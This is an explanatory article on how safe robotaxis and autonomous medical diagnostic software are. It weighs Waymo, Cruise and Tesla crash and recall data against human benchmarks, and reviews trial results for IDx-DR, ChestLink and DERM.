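Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because most of the data come from Waymo or its partners. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. NHTSA can also investigate a company it suspects of misreporting. The best outside check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund.

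IIHS took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes on private land and incidents in which the automation was off. Its researchers then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 159, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no driver. Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles amount to 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

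The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though that figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo has said that California police records systematically miss crashes with only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. That may explain part of the San Francisco result, but the same problem should have affected Los Angeles. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions, so its work checks the method more than the raw data.

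A careful driver may object that the benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, but crash statistics allow an estimate of how much this could matter. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction to 10 percent and fatigue to 2.5 percent, so removing all of these crashes would roughly halve the total. If the same were true of injury crashes, and the correction for unreported injuries were dropped, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 1.3 per million miles, which is still about twice Waymo's 0.67.

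Newer cars are safer, but this explains little of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. Other taxi drivers might be the most natural comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there at the time, too few for a useful comparison of serious crashes.

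Quartz also reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on city streets that the company has already mapped. This does not bias the comparison much, because the benchmark covers similar streets in the same areas, but the result is little evidence of how safe the cars would be in a snowy town or on a country road. The percentage reduction in injury crashes also depends heavily on the human crash rate in each city. Waymo's rate varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction could therefore be much smaller in places where people already drive safely.

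In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied federal crash reports from all companies and found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Among the more serious driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 14 percent of those where the car was empty and 44 percent of those where it was occupied. If all of Waymo's cars had carried passengers, and injuries had followed this pattern, its 82 percent reduction would have been about 72 percent. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82 percent, which is good evidence that the cars do avoid crashes. But a comparison per passenger mile would be less favourable than one per mile driven, because empty miles transport nobody.

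Waymo's robotaxis are in fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers, despite another common complaint that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them. They had 88 rear-end crashes involving injury, 48 percent fewer than the roughly 169 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Rear-end collisions still make up nearly half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes because other types fell further. Waymo had 15 intersection crashes, for example, where the benchmark predicts 404. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports IIHS results showing that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40 percent less often, though some individual cars may well have braked for no good reason.

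The comparison does not depend on who was to blame, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Blame does help to show what kinds of mistake remain. Understanding AI read the reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was hurt or an airbag inflated:

- In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 while it was waiting at a stop sign or red light.
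- In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction.
- In 12, someone else ran into a moving Waymo.
- In two, including the one near the Golden Gate Bridge, nothing touched the Waymo.
- In four, the fault was mixed or unclear. One of these was a collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Understanding AI concluded that Waymo could not have prevented most of the crashes, and that when its cars did contribute, they had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. But Waymo wrote the reports, and Jang's study suggests that companies' accounts can make it hard to tell which vehicle struck the other. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that it was the automated vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them. A journalist may read the accounts more critically,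 but would still have only the company's version of most crashes.

### What other companies publish

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Without a company's mileage, nobody can tell whether its number of crashes is high or low.

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Tesla redacts the crash descriptions in its federal reports, so outsiders can't review them as they could Waymo's. For much of that period, Tesla's cars also had a company monitor on board, so a clean record would partly reflect human supervision.

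Tesla had recorded 3.1 million driverless miles by October 2026. At the crash rates Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, people would have had about ten injury crashes over that distance, so three or fewer would be reasonable evidence that Tesla's cars were safer. Human drivers would have had only about half a serious crash on average, so even a record of zero would not be meaningful evidence that Tesla's cars had fewer of them. For a proper comparison, Tesla would have to publish its driverless miles by city and month, and identify which crashes happened with no monitor in the car.

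Understanding AI counted five injury crashes for Zoox and two for May Mobility over the same months, some with a safety driver on board. Both fleets are small. In China, Apollo Go had claimed more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026. That would be enough for a useful comparison, but the government releases no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove people's posts about crashes.

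Jang compared the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. The ratio was similar, at 14 to 100, without the company that had the most crashes, but so few crashes remained that the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 45 per 100. Other companies' cars may also be good at avoiding the vehicle in front, but the method cannot show how often they crash. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the current system for collecting data "isn't good enough" to monitor driverless cars continuously as their numbers grow.

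## How driverless cars fail in unusual situations

Driverless cars can crash less often than human drivers and still make mistakes that few people would make. These mistakes can happen when a car meets a situation that neither its training nor its rules cover. The software still has to act, and it may treat the situation as a more familiar one.

A large fleet of driverless cars often encounters rare situations. If something happens once in every 10 million miles, a company that tests its cars for a million miles has about a 90 percent chance of never encountering it. A fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's was in February 2026, would encounter it every two or three weeks. Most human drivers never would, but those who did could usually work out what to do from general knowledge, such as what deep water does to a car.

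Cars in a fleet also share faults because they run the same software. If 3,000 human drivers each make a certain mistake on one day in 3,000, on average one of them makes it each day. If 3,000 robotaxis share a fault that appears on one day in 3,000, they go years without making the mistake and then all make it at once. The long-run average is the same, but a city can cope with one stalled car a day much more easily than with a whole fleet stalled at once, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

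Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling in the month that California banned its cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard".

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise and General Motors later published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) reported to a California regulator that this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

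*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two investigations into a single timeline. The empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

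| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | On the road | Cruise's software |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 before | The woman is crossing the Cruise car's lane | Predicts that she will be clear in time, and keeps accelerating |
| 4.8 before | She is in the Nissan's lane, and the Nissan is approaching | Predicts paths on which the two could meet, but does not consider a collision between them |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Keeps its speed, and loses track of her about a second later |
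| 0.78 before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake, and speeds up slightly |
| 0.25 before | She is directly ahead | Detects something in the way, and commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers an impact from the side |
| 0.23 after | The left front wheel runs over her | Continues to brake |
| 1.8 after | The car stops, then moves again about a twentieth of a second later | Begins to pull over |
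| 5.8 after | A front wheel has been slipping because her body is resisting the car's movement | Detects a problem with the car's motion, and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 after | The car stops with her underneath | Has still not recognised a person there |

The Nissan's driver, who fled, hit the woman first. But Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Exponent found no broken hardware or software. The engineers had not built a system that could keep track of a pedestrian after another car hit her. Some Cruise staff called the idea that it should have done so an "insane hypothetical".

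The car pulled over because its software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was on the road (Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). Moving out of traffic would have been sensible after a light scrape along the side. This manoeuvre was the car's fallback for reaching a minimal risk condition, but the software chose it using the same mistaken picture of the scene that had contributed to the crash. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet, and it stopped sooner only because a slipping wheel triggered a different safety function.

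A fallback that moves the car is safe only if the software can still correctly identify what is around and underneath it, which is less likely after a collision. Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds, by which time it was already moving, and one of them had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet. Koopman's second analysis, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for a person's confirmation. A stationary car can block an ambulance or cause another crash, but here the wait would have lasted only seconds. The issue remains, since Waymo's cars can also pull over after a collision without a person's confirmation.

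By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff who briefed officials that day did not mention it. They played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the staff meant to mislead anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Regulators learn about most unusual failures from the companies themselves, so an incomplete account can leave a dangerous fallback in use.

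### Waymo and stopped school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

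Atlanta's schools reported six cases of Waymo cars failing to stop for school buses between May and 11 November (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Austin's school district reported 19 since the start of the school year. In one, a student had just passed in front of the car and was still crossing the road (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the September incident an "edge case" for a robotaxi (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), although school buses stop on city streets every school day.

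In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software update dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software had long included a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the way.

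The software had passed 100 million miles in July, a month before the faulty release existed, so even a perfect record over that distance could not have revealed the fault. An update can improve a car's driving in general but make it worse in one situation, and the fleet's earlier mileage is then a poor guide to how the car will handle that situation.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a correction before its next regular release. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Because Waymo owns the cars and can update them remotely, none had to go to a garage. The recall, which in the United States is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, followed in a report dated 10 December. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

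The fault probably does not explain every incident. Atlanta's count starts in May, before the August release, and Austin's school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, the latest of them after every car had received the correction (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)). By mid-January 2026, Austin's total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

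In one of the January incidents, the cause was instead a remote assistant's wrong answer. On the morning of the 12th, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. It asked its remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says that six vehicles passed the bus in all, and describes the other five only as passenger vehicles. Machines are therefore not alone in making this mistake, but Waymo's cars are odd in that they often stopped correctly before driving on.

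On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

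### Speed near schools

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Parents were dropping off their children, a crossing guard was on duty and several cars were double-parked. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place, whether it kept to the speed limit and what it did after the impact (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

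Waymo told Fox News that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Peer review means that other researchers have examined the method, but not necessarily this use of it. To check that, they would need the car's data, including how far away the child was when first visible.

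A rough calculation suggests the claim is plausible. If the software and the human driver both brake hard, at about 0.8 times the acceleration due to gravity, the driver would hit the child at 14 mph instead of 6 mph by starting to brake only a quarter of a second later than the software.

But in this comparison, both drivers are already doing 17 mph. On the same assumptions, a person approaching at 10 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. A careful driver might well have slowed down on seeing the crossing guard, the children and the double-parked cars. Waymo's model compares reactions, but NHTSA is mainly asking whether the car was cautious enough. The lower impact speed is still a benefit, since a child is much less likely to be badly hurt at 6 mph than at 14.

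Tesla faces a complaint about speed as well. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that the company's robotaxis break the limit in active school zones. It opened a case on 9 October covering an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles, as Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) reported. The evidence so far consists of three videos from social media and four incidents in NHTSA's records, with no crashes or injuries. This is not yet a formal investigation. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to begin one, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026). (It is separately examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.)

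Four incidents are too few to show how common the behaviour is. If the allegation is right, though, the same error could recur at the same school each morning, because Tesla's software sets the speed of every car in its fleet. The cause is unlikely to be a passing lapse of attention, as it may be when a human driver misses a school sign.

### Floods and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. Better sensors alone would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. The software's error was to slow the car when most drivers would have stopped.

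Driverless cars have also failed at freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reviewed one case from 11 April and five from 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Seven similar mistakes in one area on one day are consistent with a shared fault. Across the incidents, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

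Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars and finished updating their software on 29 June. The update was supposed to help the cars recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. On 5 November, three more Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November (CBS News, 2026, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere but continued testing with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company pointed out that the incidents on US 101 had caused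 no collisions or injuries.

### Sending a fix to every car

Developers reasonably answer the worry about shared faults by pointing out that one software update can correct thousands of cars, while a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. The school-bus record supports part of this argument. Once Waymo had a correction, the company installed it on every affected car in 12 days, faster than any driving school or police campaign could change the habits of 3,000 people.

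Finding the cause took longer than delivering the repair. Waymo recorded the first incident it later linked to the fault on 22 September, and the last car received the correction eight weeks later, on 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time, although the share of cars still running the faulty version shrank towards the end. The fault had reached the cars through the same system that delivered the repair.

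The correction did not end the incidents either. Austin recorded 19 more in roughly the first three months of the school year and another five in the eight weeks or so to mid-January, a period that included the winter holidays. That looks like an improvement, particularly as Waymo was expanding its service area in the city. Updating the cars also could not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer, as happened on 12 January.

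Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT in December 2025 that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. He may have been right, since many people illegally pass stopped buses, but he gave no violation rates for the cars or for human drivers. The cars have received no citations since March 2026, which is more encouraging, but that period includes a long summer holiday, and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it. NHTSA would get a clearer answer by using Waymo's recordings to compare violations per stopped bus before and after each update.

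A company can act faster by narrowing the operational design domain while it looks for a cause. On the day of the April flood, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This reduced the risk within hours, before engineers had developed a final remedy, but did not eliminate it. In May, Waymo had to pause service in parts of Georgia and Texas after cars entered flooded streets.

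On 20 November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025) of NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo "respectfully declined", according to the district's police chief, whom Koopman quotes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. The company answered public criticism by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries, but that rate is an average across all of its driving, so it is weak evidence of how safe the cars are in the few seconds when a child steps off a bus.

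## Diagnosis without a clinician

Diagnosis is one of the easier tasks to do without a person, and a few companies have done so. An automated medical test usually answers one question about one kind of image, whereas a driverless car has to cope with whatever appears on the road, including school buses and floods. Researchers can therefore measure how often the test is wrong by comparing its results with those of a better examination in several hundred patients.

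Most medical AI still advises a clinician. In the MASAI trial, for example, software scored the mammograms, but radiologists decided which women to call back. Rarer systems give a final result without a clinician reading the image, and a patient may go home based on that result.

### Advice and decisions in American law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the FDA's current guidance on decision support, lists four criteria that the software must meet:

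1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and a revised text on 29 January. The guidance replaced a 2022 version. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics accused the 2022 version of adding conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

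The third criterion requires software to support a professional's judgement, not replace or direct it. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive fails because the FDA considers that it does one or the other. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides from a March briefing, illustrates the exception with pairs of examples. The exception covers a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA regulates the program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because the doctor has little time to consider anything else. The exception also covers a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft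 report with a proposed diagnosis, but not one that analyses the image to produce those findings.

The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it expects to be worse in urgent decisions. But the fourth criterion for exemption only requires that a professional be able to review the software's recommendation. The radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment could see the whole image and still followed many wrong suggestions, so in practice professionals may defer to exempt software more than lawmakers assumed.

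Software that reads images fails the first criterion whether or not a doctor checks the result. American law therefore treats both an AI that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist and an AI that replaces the radiologist as devices. The FDA authorises them for different uses, and it has authorised one eye test for use without a clinician interpreting the image.

### How the eye test works

That test is IDx-DR, which its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells as LumineticsCore. It checks for "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy or for diabetic swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina. Its operational design domain is limited to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

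*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which a staff member photographs each retina twice, once centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, an algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and area covered. If the photographs are inadequate, it indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times.

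A second algorithm then examines the four photographs. It has separate detectors for the typical signs of the disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits. The developers trained most of the detectors as individual neural networks, on more than a million small patches of retinal images in total. Another trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient.

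The software can give only two diagnoses. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient should see an eye specialist. If it does not, the patient should repeat the test, normally after a year. When the photographs remain unusable, the software gives no diagnosis and the patient is referred. A patient referred for this reason loses little except time, as long as they attend the appointment.

### The 2018 trial

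In 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care practices in the United States. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took stereoscopic images of the same patients, along with scans that measure the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the experts' photographs without knowing the software's results. The comparison was demanding because these photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images.

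The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and specificity was 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7). The software produced a diagnosis for 96.1 percent of the patients the readers had graded.

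The paper presents these figures as beating targets of 85 and 82.5 percent. The sensitivity estimate was above 85 percent, but its confidence interval extends below that target, so the true sensitivity might miss it. The formal statistical test used a lower threshold of 75 percent.

Most of the 25 cases the software missed were less serious. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye through a lens detected 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases on the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so they cannot show that the software would beat a specialist in the same clinic.

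An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory collection of images. Sensitivity fell ten points in real clinics, partly because the photographers were less experienced and partly because the reference standard was better. That drop is a good reason to distrust laboratory figures for other systems. IDx, which Abràmoff founded and which then owned the test, funded the trial. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept IDx away from the results until the end.

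### What the figures mean for 1,000 patients

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test is right in people whose condition is already known. A patient with a result wants to know how likely that result is to be right, which also depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease.

The trial recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to obtain enough cases. Among the other participants, 97 of 500 had more than mild disease, so 20 percent is a realistic prevalence for similar clinics. If the software assesses 1,000 such patients, the trial's rates give these numbers.

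| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers | 174 | 74 | 248 |
| Software clears | 26 | 726 | 752 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The software misses 26 people and wrongly refers 74. The predictive values follow from the rows:

Positive predictive value = 174 ÷ 248 ≈ 70 percent

Negative predictive value = 726 ÷ 752 ≈ 97 percent

A referred patient has about a 70 percent chance of having the disease, and a cleared patient has about a 3 percent chance. The clinic would have to photograph about 1,040 people to produce 1,000 diagnoses, because some people would get no usable pictures.

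If the prevalence were 5 percent, the same software would miss only six people in 1,000 but wrongly refer 88. The positive predictive value would fall to about 33 percent, and the negative predictive value would rise to about 99 percent. A company can therefore truthfully quote a very high negative predictive value for a mediocre test if few of the people tested are ill.

The 26 missed patients may have to wait until their next test for another chance of a correct diagnosis. If the chance of a miss were the same at that test, about three of them would be missed again. The number could be higher, because whatever hid the disease the first time may still be there, or lower, because disease that gets worse should become easier to detect.

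The test looks better when the alternative is no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. If half of the 200 people with the disease saw a specialist who never made a mistake, the specialist would find 100 cases. The software would flag 174 if everyone took the test at their ordinary doctor's appointment. The software's advantage depends on whether the people it refers then see the specialist.

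There is some evidence that the test reaches more people. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) summarises ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 percent. However, completing screening is only one step towards preventing blindness.

### The eye test outside the trial

A German diabetes hospital had much less favourable results. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients admitted there in 2020 and 2021. The software gave a diagnosis for only 555 of them (63 percent). Staff could not get pictures of 92 patients, and the software rejected the pictures of the other 228.

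In the German study, staff could not use eye drops or retake photographs the software had rejected. In the American trial, 65 percent of patients had usable photographs on the first attempt, almost the same as in Germany. The trial's figure of 96 percent therefore depended on repeated attempts and, for nearly a quarter of patients, on eye drops. A busy clinic that skips these steps will send many more people to a specialist.

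Small pupils and cataracts were common obstacles to diagnosis. Among patients whose pupils measured less than 3 millimetres, the software could diagnose only 32 percent. The patients it diagnosed had an average age of 46, compared with 61 for those whose pictures it rejected, although older people with diabetes particularly need the test. With practice, a medical student's share of unusable examinations fell from 47 percent on the first day to zero on the fourth, but it rose to 19 percent after a break of more than six months.

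The German version sorts patients into four grades of disease. When it gave a diagnosis, its grade matched an ophthalmologist's examination in 54 percent of cases. It gave a more severe grade in 41 percent and a milder one in 5 percent, including only two patients with severe disease. Some of the overestimates would not matter in America, where the test does not refer people with mild disease. The ophthalmologists may also have missed faint signs, but when they graded the photographs themselves, they gave milder grades than the software about as often. Hunfeld and colleagues concluded that a physician should continue to supervise the system.

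The patients also differed from those in the trial. Many had already had eye treatment and some were children, so part of the hospital's use fell outside what the FDA had authorised. The study is still relevant, because clinics may well be tempted to use a convenient test on patients it wasn't designed for.

The definition of a case can change the software's error rate. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, describes a Dutch study in which the software's sensitivity for the same patients and photographs was 91 percent on one grading scale and 68 percent on another.

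The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the test, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, though this does not show how many patients each clinic tests. Among the competitors that followed, EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity of about 96 percent and a specificity of 88 percent in a trial of 942 patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*, another 2026 review. AEYE-DS, which works with a handheld camera, had a sensitivity of 92 to 93 percent and produced a result for over 99 percent of patients. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes its trials, which the maker ran in more than 1,200 people. None of these trials compared the systems on the same patients, so the differences in results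 may partly reflect who took part.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues a report only when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high certainty. Radiologists read the rest. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, ChestLink became the first autonomous chest X-ray system to receive European certification in 2022, in risk class IIb (the highest is III). Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

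Normal X-rays make up much of a radiologist's work. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 evidence review, found that published rates of abnormality range from 1 to 20 percent. In Britain, about 330,000 X-rays of all kinds have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026).

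Developers reduce the risk of clearing a sick patient by setting a stricter threshold for calling an X-ray normal. Nash and colleagues report that systems tuned for autonomous use have reached sensitivities above 99 percent, but with specificities of only 28 to 67 percent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal. At a sensitivity of 99 percent, the software would mistakenly clear one abnormal X-ray. It would also clear between 252 and 603 of the 900 normal ones. Low specificity mainly limits the time saved, since a radiologist reads every X-ray that the software does not clear. Oxipit expects ChestLink to handle 15 to 40 percent of a hospital's daily reporting.

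Before certification, ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision. Its maker, Oxipit, claimed a sensitivity of 99 percent and "zero clinically relevant errors" in this period, and now advertises a sensitivity of 99.9 percent. These are the company's own figures, and the error claim depends on which mistakes count as clinically relevant.

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, a 2025 study, tested ChestEye, a related Oxipit product meant to help radiologists, on 1,470 patients. ChestEye labelled 93 of the 263 abnormal X-rays as having no findings. That error rate would be far too high for a system working alone, but it cannot be applied to ChestLink, which has a stricter threshold and clears only the X-rays it classifies as normal with the highest confidence.

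At each hospital, Oxipit first runs its software on old X-rays that radiologists have already reported on. Once the software is working alone, staff receive a daily summary of the cases it has cleared. The summary does not reveal missed tumours, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists also read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. If the software had wrongly cleared one in 500, radiologists would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one mistake.

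British hospitals cannot use ChestLink this way yet. UK radiation rules require a human to sign each report, according to Nash and colleagues. They also point out that the profession has no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Old scars, for example, may be normal in one patient and worrying in another.

### Discharging patients with suspected skin cancer

The stakes are higher with DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, because it can discharge a patient whose family doctor suspects cancer. NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, describes the process in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Staff photograph the mark on the patient's skin with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. The software classifies it as one of several cancers or pre-cancers, an unusual mole, or something benign. If the mark has features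 of more than one type, the software chooses the most serious.

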